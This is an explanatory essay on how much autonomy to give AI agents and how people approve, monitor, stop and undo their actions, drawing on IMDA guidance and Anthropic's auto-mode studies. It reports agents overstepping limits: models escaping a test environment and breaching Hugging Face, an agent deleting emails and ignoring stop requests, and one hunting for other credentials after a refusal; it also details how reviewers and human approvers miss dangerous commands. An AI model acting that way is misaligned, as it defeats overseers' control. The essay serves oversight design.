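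The Knight First Amendment Institute proposes autonomy certificates to show others an agent's level of autonomy. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it operates with a particular model, set of tools and setting. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate, so a developer who added a database tool would have to renew it. A certificate would help a retailer that buys an agent and cannot inspect it. But agents change often, and a certificate describes how much the user is involved without establishing that the agent is safe at that level.

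### Choosing the degree

One agent can have different degrees of authority for different actions. According to IMDA, the harm a failure would cause depends on how much error the work can tolerate, how sensitive the data is and whether the organisation can reverse the action. An organisation can easily reschedule a meeting, for example, but it can't unsend an email to a customer. IMDA also says that failure is more likely when the task is more complex and when the agent has more freedom in carrying it out.

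Access to outside systems matters because it makes leaks and planted instructions possible. Scale matters too, since a small error rate can produce many errors when an agent acts thousands of times.

Some invented figures for the retailer show how these factors combine. Suppose 0.2% of the 5,000 merges are wrong and each costs 5 euros in staff time to repair. The expected loss, which is the average over many such jobs, is 10 errors at 5 euros each, or 50 euros. Suppose the agent also sends 5,000 emails, and 0.2% of them disclose one customer's data to another at a cost of 500 euros each. The error rate is the same, but the expected loss from the emails is 5,000 euros.

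An employee would need fourteen hours to check 5,000 actions, which would cost about 280 euros at 20 euros an hour. Checking every merge would cost over five times as much as the errors. Checking every email would be worthwhile if she caught even one of the ten disclosures, though how many she catches depends on how attentive she stays. The retailer could reasonably let the agent merge records without approval and have a sample checked afterwards, but require approval for the emails.

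But an average can hide rare, very large losses. An error rate of 0.2% might mean ten scattered errors in every job, or it might mean 499 jobs with no errors and one in which every action is wrong. The expected loss from the emails is 5,000 euros either way, but in the second case it comes as a single loss of 2.5 million euros, which could bankrupt the retailer. Agents are prone to the second pattern because they can apply one mistake to every record, for example by pairing each customer's name with the next customer's address.

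Testing may not reveal the problem either. If one job in 500 goes completely wrong, twenty trial jobs have about a 96% chance of finishing without an error. IMDA recommends repeating tests many times on varied data to look for unlikely failures, especially high-impact ones. A limit can help even when nobody knows how likely a failure is. If the agent has to stop after every 100 emails until an employee has checked a few, an error that affects all 100 should cost no more than 50,000 euros, provided she notices it.

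### Three deployments

In IMDA's framework, several companies describe how they made these choices. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. The remaining 10%, such as security changes, are off limits to the agent.

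However, the scoring itself involves judgement, because whether an action is reversible depends on its effects as well as on whether the software has an undo function. Dayos counts requests for access as fully reversible. It can withdraw access from the wrong person, but that person may already have copied confidential files.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sets different rules for each type of action in CodeBuddy, its programming agent. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project or for that command. This is somewhat surprising, since a command can do far more damage than an edit. As a safeguard, CodeBuddy monitors commands and asks for approval again if one looks suspicious, even if the user has approved a similar one. Users can loosen the rules for a low-risk project,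 such as an internal documentation site, and tighten them for one with access to live systems.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, increased its agents' authority in stages. From October 2025 it gave programming agents only to its own employees, who could use them only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging and a list of approved tool servers. A second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case study, extends the agents to other government agencies and then to contractors. GovTech also lets users run agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a command can affect, so that the agents can run some commands without asking.

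### The case against full autonomy

Under the graded approach, some tasks suit an agent that never asks permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the highest level of autonomy should be ruled out. All four worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" ranks systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools and their inputs, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. The highest level is a fully autonomous agent, defined as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints."

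Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, since an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful. But risks to safety, privacy and security also grow, and misplaced trust makes them worse. The researchers found no clear benefit that only full autonomy provides. They also described a false alarm in which American computers showed over 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

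The analysis draws on earlier research and product descriptions and does not measure how much harm agents cause at each level. Still, there is a good reason to treat code differently. Developers can list what an agent with a fixed set of tools is able to do and block the dangerous parts, but an agent that writes its own code can combine operations in ways they never considered. Anthropic takes a similar precaution in Claude Code. When an automated reviewer takes over from the user, Claude Code cancels standing permissions that would let the agent run any code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the reviewer.

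The weak point of the proposed ban is its definition of "fully autonomous". If writing and running code is enough to make an agent fully autonomous, the ban covers CodeBuddy and most other programming agents, even when a user approves every command. If the agent must also be able to go beyond its constraints, a programming agent in a secure sandbox is acceptable, and the argument comes close to the graded approach. The second reading fits better with Mitchell and colleagues' support for "semi-autonomous" systems that keep some human control. In *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, an interview from the Institute for Security and Technology, Mitchell likewise described her concern as a matter of shifting attention towards guardrails, security and privacy.

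*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of open-source software projects' AI policies, found that several projects accept contributions written with AI help but forbid fully autonomous agents. But at least one project has replaced its ban on AI-generated contributions with guidance for agents.

The Knight First Amendment Institute accepts that the risks of its highest level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but it suggests two exceptions. The first is when a person's involvement might make the result worse because the information is too complex for people to follow. The second is when a developer runs the agent in a closed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world. To rely on the first exception, the developer would have to show for each task that people make the results worse.

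*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) responds directly to Mitchell and colleagues. It defends agents that act within a delegated scope, use authenticated credentials and have a duty to serve their users' interests. It argues that the question now is how open online platforms should be to such agents. The point about delegated scope is sound but does little to defend full autonomy, since Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that can exceed their scope. The paper also cites heavy investment in agents, which explains why companies will probably build them but does not justify building them. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) sets out more concrete conditions for reliable autonomous systems, including narrow permissions, checks on risky actions, audit trails and ways to reverse changes.

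All of these replies assume that the limits hold. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. The case weakens the Knight Institute's exception for closed environments, because a developer can wrongly believe that an environment is closed.

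Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, drew a different lesson from the incident, arguing that calling an agent reckless is a category error and that its behaviour is evidence about the developer's testing, containment and release decisions. She wanted duties to test systems before deployment, liability for foreseeable harm, and enforceable criteria for releasing autonomous capabilities. Under these criteria, a developer could release a more autonomous agent once it had shown that the limits work. Mitchell and colleagues also call for new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits and cannot override them, but they would keep some human control even over a system far more capable than today's.

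## Approval: who checks an action before it happens

An organisation may want a person to review some actions before even a tightly limited agent takes them. The retailer might set a checkpoint that holds every email from its record-merging agent until an employee clicks "approve". The click alone doesn't show whether she compared the email with both customers' records or approved it without reading it.

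### When an approval is real oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can serve that purpose only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

The employee has causal power if she can make a relevant difference, for example if her refusal keeps the email from going out. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, which only seem to give control. If she rejects a merge and the agent makes the same change by editing the two records separately, her refusal was a pseudo-option. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash. This also affects how much blame they can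 fairly bear.

Epistemic access means that the employee knows enough about what the system is about to do, what could go wrong and what her options would achieve. A request that reads "merge 20817 into 11946" gives her nothing to base a decision on. If the screen puts the two customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and recent orders side by side, she can see that one is 71 and the other 38.

Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing self-driving vehicles, so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Approving merges for fourteen hours would have the same effect on most people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concludes from the need for self-control that the overseer's job has to be stimulating and leave her some autonomy.

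An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk. She may not want to if her manager judges her by the number of merges finished by Friday. Paperwork can also weaken this motivation. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let a doubtful output pass because they cannot think how to justify stopping it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act barely addresses intentions, since it deals with what overseers are able to do.

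All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough for a particular job. The conditions therefore cannot show whether an approval step is good enough, but they do help identify what is wrong with one. A clearer screen would not help an employee whose refusals have no effect, and a working "reject" button would not help if she has stopped reading.

People stop reading approval requests for two reasons, which call for different remedies. Approval fatigue comes from too many requests, so asking less often should reduce it. Automation bias comes from trust in the system, and it grows as the system gets better. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works reliably, it is rational for people to attend to other tasks, and a long run without bad consequences can then make them careless. MDDI expects the problem to increase as agents become more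 capable. If 0.2% of the retailer's merges are wrong, the employee sees about 500 correct ones for each error, and halving the number of requests would not make her more suspicious of the next one.

### Oversight rules that people cannot carry out

Some critics doubt that people can do this work at all. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on public-sector algorithms, such as programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some of these policies forbid decisions made solely by a machine. Others require that officials be free to override the machine, or that human oversight be "meaningful".

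Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight any of the policies requires. London police officers who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct at three times the true rate. American judges overrode risk scores, but often to detain defendants whose scores supported release. Explaining an algorithm's output is a popular remedy, but explanations sometimes led people to trust the algorithm more even when it was wrong.

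This also means, more troublingly, that an oversight rule can remove the objection to a flawed algorithm without preventing the harm. An agency that wants to use an algorithm with known flaws can answer critics by promising that an official will make the final decision, even if the official cannot catch the flaws. Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their own discretion. He argues that if the court would not have accepted the tool without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for accepting it with that oversight.

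The same reasoning applies to a company that would never let an agent run commands unsupervised on its live systems but stops worrying once a programmer has to click "approve". However, Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody in the courtroom can check, whereas a competent programmer can often check whether a command will delete a folder. People sometimes catch wrong predictions too, and Green mentions that staff who used a child-welfare screening tool in Pennsylvania overrode many of its errors. Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has worked out what makes it effective.

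Green's remedy, which he calls institutional oversight, would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the algorithm. A private company has no public to ask for approval, but it could still require evidence that its oversight works. The retailer would then measure how many bad emails its employees catch before relying on them.

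### Checkpoints and signs of rubber-stamping

IMDA also starts from the view that approvals lose their value when there are too many of them. It recommends keeping them for four kinds of action:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law. For the retailer, this might mean merging two accounts when one has a stored payment card.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, payments and messages, which include all of the agent's emails.
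- Unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. An attempt to merge two customers with different dates of birth would be a good candidate.
- Actions that users choose for themselves, since some are more cautious than others. The sales manager might want to approve any change to her ten largest accounts.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to state the risk, without pages of logs. A reviewer only needs to approve or reject a simple action, but may need to edit a plan. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking reviewers for a written reason before they approve or reject. Asking in both cases avoids the bias that worried Sterz and colleagues, because approving no longer takes less writing than rejecting. If nobody is available to answer, the software should refuse the action.

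IMDA advises organisations to monitor for low override rates and very short response times, which may be signs of rubber-stamping. A reviewer whose decisions differ sharply from her colleagues' may also need attention. Training should cover how a particular agent tends to fail. For example, X0PA, a recruitment software company, trains its users to expect that its agents may misread unusual career paths, and it leaves shortlisting and final selection to people.

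The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If ten of the retailer's 5,000 merges are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrides only 0.2% of the merges, which is close to the 0% of an employee who approves everything. The retailer could learn much more by planting a few wrong merges in the queue, which the software would never carry out, and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

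Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study, published in August, that compared users' approvals with auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces those approvals in Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

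Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command, while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but even testers who had seen few requests missed most of the dangerous commands.

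Anthropic's figures on ordinary use of Claude Code support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of individual requests, most of which are probably harmless, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. A user who asked for a new payment page can tell whether a plan for it makes sense, whereas the agent's fortieth command of the afternoon may mean little to her. The rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it does not show that they catch dangerous ones, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different design.

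These results would change the retailer's decision about checking its emails. In the earlier example, ten of the 5,000 emails disclosed another customer's data, each disclosure cost 500 euros, and having an employee check every email cost about 280 euros. If she caught 13.6% of the disclosures, she would save about 680 euros, which would justify the checking, but at 5% she would save only 250 euros, less than the checking cost. Nearly all of the emails come after the fiftieth. She may be far better at spotting a wrong address than a tester is at spotting a dangerous command, but the retailer cannot assume so.

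### What a person adds to the reviewer

Based on Anthropic's figures, using both checks would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. The reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of those. To catch those six, people would have had to answer every request in all 1,053 sessions.

If the testers' successes were independent of the reviewer's, the testers should have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, or about sixteen. They caught six, which suggests that these commands were also harder than average for people to recognise. The numbers are small, but they are evidence against the hope that people will notice what a program overlooks.

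Alternatively, the reviewer could screen every command and refer only the ones it blocks to a person. In the study, people had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked. If they judged the referred commands in the same way, they would let through 85% of those the reviewer had rightly blocked. The true figure is probably lower, because people would presumably pay more attention to a rare request that comes with a warning than to a routine one. Auto mode sometimes brings people in after a block. The blocked agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly, and the software returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

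### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study while making auto mode the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. In the August post, Anthropic also advertises that business teams using auto mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. This doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but Anthropic also chose the comparison and the dangerous commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, which probably favored Anthropic's reviewer, because Anthropic built it to block destructive commands.

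The testers were paid to complete tasks in a test environment, where they could reasonably assume that nothing would do real harm. A programmer whose own work is at stake might read more carefully, so the study may well exaggerate how badly people do. But many real users have already stopped checking. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some class of commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A study in which every user read every request would be further from normal practice.

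Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

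This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Anthropic advises people to review changes to important live systems by hand, so manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that alone would lower auto mode's percentage.

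Earlier tests, from March 2026, give a better idea of the reviewer's own errors. Anthropic ran 10,000 real tool calls from its employees through the reviewer, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, usually because the reviewer misjudged the user's consent. With so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people had caught some of what the reviewer then missed.

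In the March results, the reviewer's quick first filter by itself missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. A second, slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. It removes most of the false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, though a hospital might prefer the opposite balance.

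The company does not claim that its reviewer is better than a careful person. In March, it described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice is consistent with the human success rate of 13.6%, which is an average for people answering a stream of routine requests. The study did not measure how well an engineer reviews a single change to a database she is responsible for.

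### Independent studies

People did much better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 participants without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, files, payments and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another had an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance. Based on the published figures, the first group stopped about 60% of the overreaching actions and the second about 54%. With so few participants, that difference is too small to show which of the two methods works better.

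Yan's conditions favoured human approval much more than Anthropic's did. Participants answered at most 18 requests, described in plain language, and had practised on examples of each kind of consequence. More than a third of the actions were bad, a much higher share than in real use, so participants who stayed alert soon found one. Yan's results still suggest that people can judge an agent's actions when the requests are few and understandable. They also show that Anthropic's 89% does not hold for every automated reviewer or every kind of overreach.

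Professional programmers may review an agent's actions less carefully than its code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents about seven types of action, including reading secret files, connecting to the internet and running destructive commands. About 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said so, which was not significantly lower than among the rest. Code review cannot make up for this, because a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

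Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because they suspected that heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than others for six of the seven types. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general, though people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness in a survey.

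People may also not realize they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people complete six programming tasks each with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. The participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases. In the other 43, they handed over faulty code, and in 79% of those they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

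Confidence was therefore a poor guide to who had checked properly, but time was a better one. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they found the error, perhaps because they were reading. This somewhat supports IMDA's use of response times as a warning sign. But finding and fixing an error itself takes time, so the gap does not prove that slowing people down would make them more accurate.

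A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but not for long. They solved 12 of 24 tasks with a hidden error when the task came straight after one in which the checks had openly failed, but only one of 11 when a single trouble-free task came in between. The groups are very small, but the pattern is consistent with trust returning quickly after a success. Dissanayake and colleagues studied the review of finished code, which gives people more time and context than a permission request does.

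Supervision can also prevent mistakes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents on websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, mainly because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. They also tended to follow the agent's path and notice less of the rest of the page. Stopping at every surprise is sensible when shopping online, but it would be impractical for an agent that has to work overnight.

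### Requests that people can judge

Approval can fail because users are tired or trusting, but also because many requests lack the information a careful person would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the request was uninformative. One request was to run a file called setup.py, which sounds routine but allows any code in the file to run.

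In those cases, the approver needs to see what the command will do, and reading its text more closely would not have been enough. Tencent's CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands, for instance that a command will back up a database without changing it. This helps as long as the explanation is right, but a user who needs it may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the computer and records which files the command changes and which network connections it makes. Caper condenses this record into a short report for the approver, which is a language model, though a person could use the same sort of report. If the approver objects, Caper reverses the changes and gives the agent a reason. Caper had a lower rate of harmful outcomes than six existing systems on two sets of tests,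 although its developers ran the comparison and built one of the sets. The method suits changes to files much better than emails or payments, whose effects happen on somebody else's computer.

Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action without careful review. A diff gives them something concrete to check. The retailer's equivalent would be a display of the customer's record before and after the merge.

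Much of the useful checking may happen before there is an action to approve. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little live monitoring, but they planned the work with the agent beforehand and tried to rule out known mistakes. If the retailer's employee reads the agent's matching rule before the job starts, she may notice that it treats any two people with the same surname and address as one customer. Fixing the rule would prevent all the father-and-son merges, and she would need to stay alert for ten minutes instead of fourteen hours. She would still miss errors that come from bad data, such as a mistyped date of birth.

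Software can also misinterpret users' answers to permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to these requests. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may only have been tired. If so, a program that offers to stop asking after ten approvals would turn inattention into standing permission. They also want users to be able to specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. If the employee rejects a merge because the agent is matching on surnames, she wants it to stop using surnames so that she doesn't tire herself out refusing the same mistake forty times.

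### Whether an automated reviewer counts as human oversight

The wording of the law does not support presenting automated reviewers as human oversight, even if they catch more than people do. Article 14 requires that natural persons (human beings) be able to oversee a high-risk system, and Sterz and colleagues likewise define human oversight as supervision by at least one natural person. On this view, a model that blocks another model's actions is part of the system that somebody has to oversee. If the retailer's hiring agent sent its rejections through an automated reviewer and no recruiter could intervene, the arrangement would fail the requirement even if the reviewer made fewer mistakes than a recruiter would.

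IMDA treats automation as a complement to human oversight. To bring problems to a person's attention, it recommends alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access, statistical methods that pick out unusual behaviour, and agents that monitor other agents. But IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously oversee all of an agent's work at scale, so in a large deployment most actions will have only an automated check.

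On a more generous view, people oversee an agent by setting the reviewer's policy and auditing the results. A finance director who sets spending limits and checks a sample of invoices controls her company's payments without approving each one. Sterz and colleagues leave some room for this view, since they count adjusting a system's settings and reversing its decisions among the ways an overseer can influence it. Anthropic's reviewer allows this kind of control. An organisation can specify which services it trusts, add actions to block, make exceptions, and list actions the reviewer must refuse even when a user asks for them.

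Policy-setting does well on some of the four conditions. A manager who tightens a rule affects every later action, and she can stay attentive more easily for an hour each week than through a fourteen-hour queue. Her knowledge is the weak point. If she sees only what the reviewer blocked, she learns about its false alarms but not its misses. To find the misses, she would also need to examine the actions it allowed, which is too late if they are irreversible. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

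Yan's experiment gives another reason for caution. Participants who wrote their own rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions, fewer than either of the other groups, and explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that went through. However, these were laypeople setting rules for four broad categories, and a company's security team could write more precise rules and test them.

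It also matters who sets the policy. Anthropic's reviewer comes with more than twenty default rules for what to block, and Anthropic decided how many dangerous actions it would miss for the sake of fewer interruptions. A company that switches the reviewer on and never looks at the settings has adopted Anthropic's judgement. The reviewer may still make the agent safer, but it is hard to say the company is overseeing anything. The claim that people oversee through policy therefore needs the same evidence that Green demands for approvals. There must be evidence that particular people examine what the reviewer does, can tell when it is failing, and change the rules when it fails.

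A small random sample will not provide that evidence when errors are rare. Suppose the retailer has an automated reviewer check its 5,000 emails, ten of which disclose another customer's data, and the reviewer misses about one in nine. Roughly one bad email gets through. An employee who reads 100 of the delivered emails has about a 2% chance of seeing it, so she will probably conclude that the reviewer misses nothing. If the retailer instead gives the reviewer 100 deliberately faulty emails that the software never sends, about eleven should get past it. The retailer can then decide whether that miss rate is acceptable and which emails an employee still needs to read before they are sent.

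## Intervention: watching, stopping and undoing

People and automated reviewers both let some bad actions through, so somebody may also have to intervene while the agent is working or afterwards. Intervening involves three abilities: noticing that something is wrong, halting the agent and restoring what it changed.

Watching, stopping and undoing can each fail while the others work. Suppose the retailer's agent starts merging fathers' customer records with their sons'. If nobody notices for three months, a good stop button will not have helped. If an employee notices at once but only the IT department can halt the agent, and everyone there has gone home, the merges continue. If she can halt it herself and does so within a minute, she still can't take back the confirmation emails customers have already received.

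### How closely people watch

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use Claude Code, provides some of the best evidence on watching. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of sessions on full automatic approval, in which the user approves nothing by hand, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users. A turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

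Anthropic takes these figures as a sign that users get better at supervising agents as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action.

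The same figures could mean that supervision becomes thinner. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarized them as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Full automatic approval removes every routine check from a session, while interruptions rise by four turns in a hundred. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching dangerous actions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone.

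We can't tell from the data which reading is right, because they don't include the problems nobody noticed. A user who interrupts 9% of turns may be catching nearly everything that goes wrong or very little of it. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own employees went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats that fall as a good sign too, and it may well be. But if a rise and a fall can both be good signs, the number of interventions is a poor measure of oversight by itself.

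Both of the headline figures are also averages over all sessions at a given level of experience, so they don't show whether the interruptions happen in sessions that run on automatic approval. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before then.

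Programmers have an advantage as supervisors because they can run the code and see whether it works. The retailer's employee has no similar test for whether two people called Okafor are the same customer. Anthropic warns that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower, or look different, where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls from agents that other companies had built on its models. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks, but in only 67% for complex ones. People therefore seem to be least involved in the tasks that are hardest to follow. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

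An agent can make up for some of this by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful because they don't depend on the user noticing anything, but an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

Users also need to see what an agent is doing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Ten of the agents showed a detailed record of their actions and reasoning, and another six gave only a summary of their reasoning. For many of the business platforms, the index could not determine whether customers can follow an individual run.

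### How much happens before a person reacts

Suppose the retailer's agent makes 300 merges a minute, enough to finish all 5,000 in about 17 minutes. An employee needs three minutes to notice that the agent is merging strangers' accounts and another minute to find the right control and stop it. By then the agent has made 300 × 4 = 1,200 merges, almost a quarter of the job. An instant stop button would only reduce this to 900, because noticing the problem takes three of the four minutes.

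If the usual 0.2% of merges are wrong, two or three of those 1,200 are errors. But if the matching rule is faulty, hundreds may be wrong. In the worst case, all 1,200 are wrong, and repairing them at 5 euros each costs 6,000 euros.

She can't react much faster than this, so the retailer has to slow the agent down or delay the consequences. At 20 merges a minute, the agent would make only 80 merges in the same four minutes, but the job would take over four hours. Delaying the consequences often slows the work less. If the email system holds every message for ten minutes, the agent can work at full speed, and an employee who reacts within four minutes can still cancel all the emails.

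### Telling the model to stop and cutting it off

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her emails anyway. She was watching on her phone and repeatedly told it to stop, but it carried on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). PC Gamer quotes her as writing that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini", the computer running the agent, to shut it down. Yue reported that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which software shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits.

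The details come from Yue's own account, but they illustrate a general problem. A message telling an agent to stop is just more text for the model to process. The model may misread it or continue anyway, and some software delivers the message only after the current step finishes.

Ending the program that carries out the model's tool calls doesn't require the model to comply. The model can then still produce text, but nothing acts on it. Revoking the agent's credentials makes the customer database and the email service refuse its requests, whichever program sends them.

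The retailer should be able both to end the agent's process and to revoke its credentials. Ending one process does not affect a second copy of the agent on another computer, and revoking one credential does not help if the agent can find another. An agent may respond to a refusal by searching for other credentials, as happened in Anthropic's incident log. To cut an agent off by revoking credentials, the retailer has to know every password and key the agent can reach.

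Some AI agents are not easy to stop. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others had none despite running autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily step in until the task was finished. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have undocumented controls, and some documented controls may not work.

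On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If the retailer's platform works like this, an employee who wants to halt the merges also has to switch off the agent that answers customers' questions. She may hesitate, and another 300 merges go through every minute she does. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a much larger all-or-nothing stop. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

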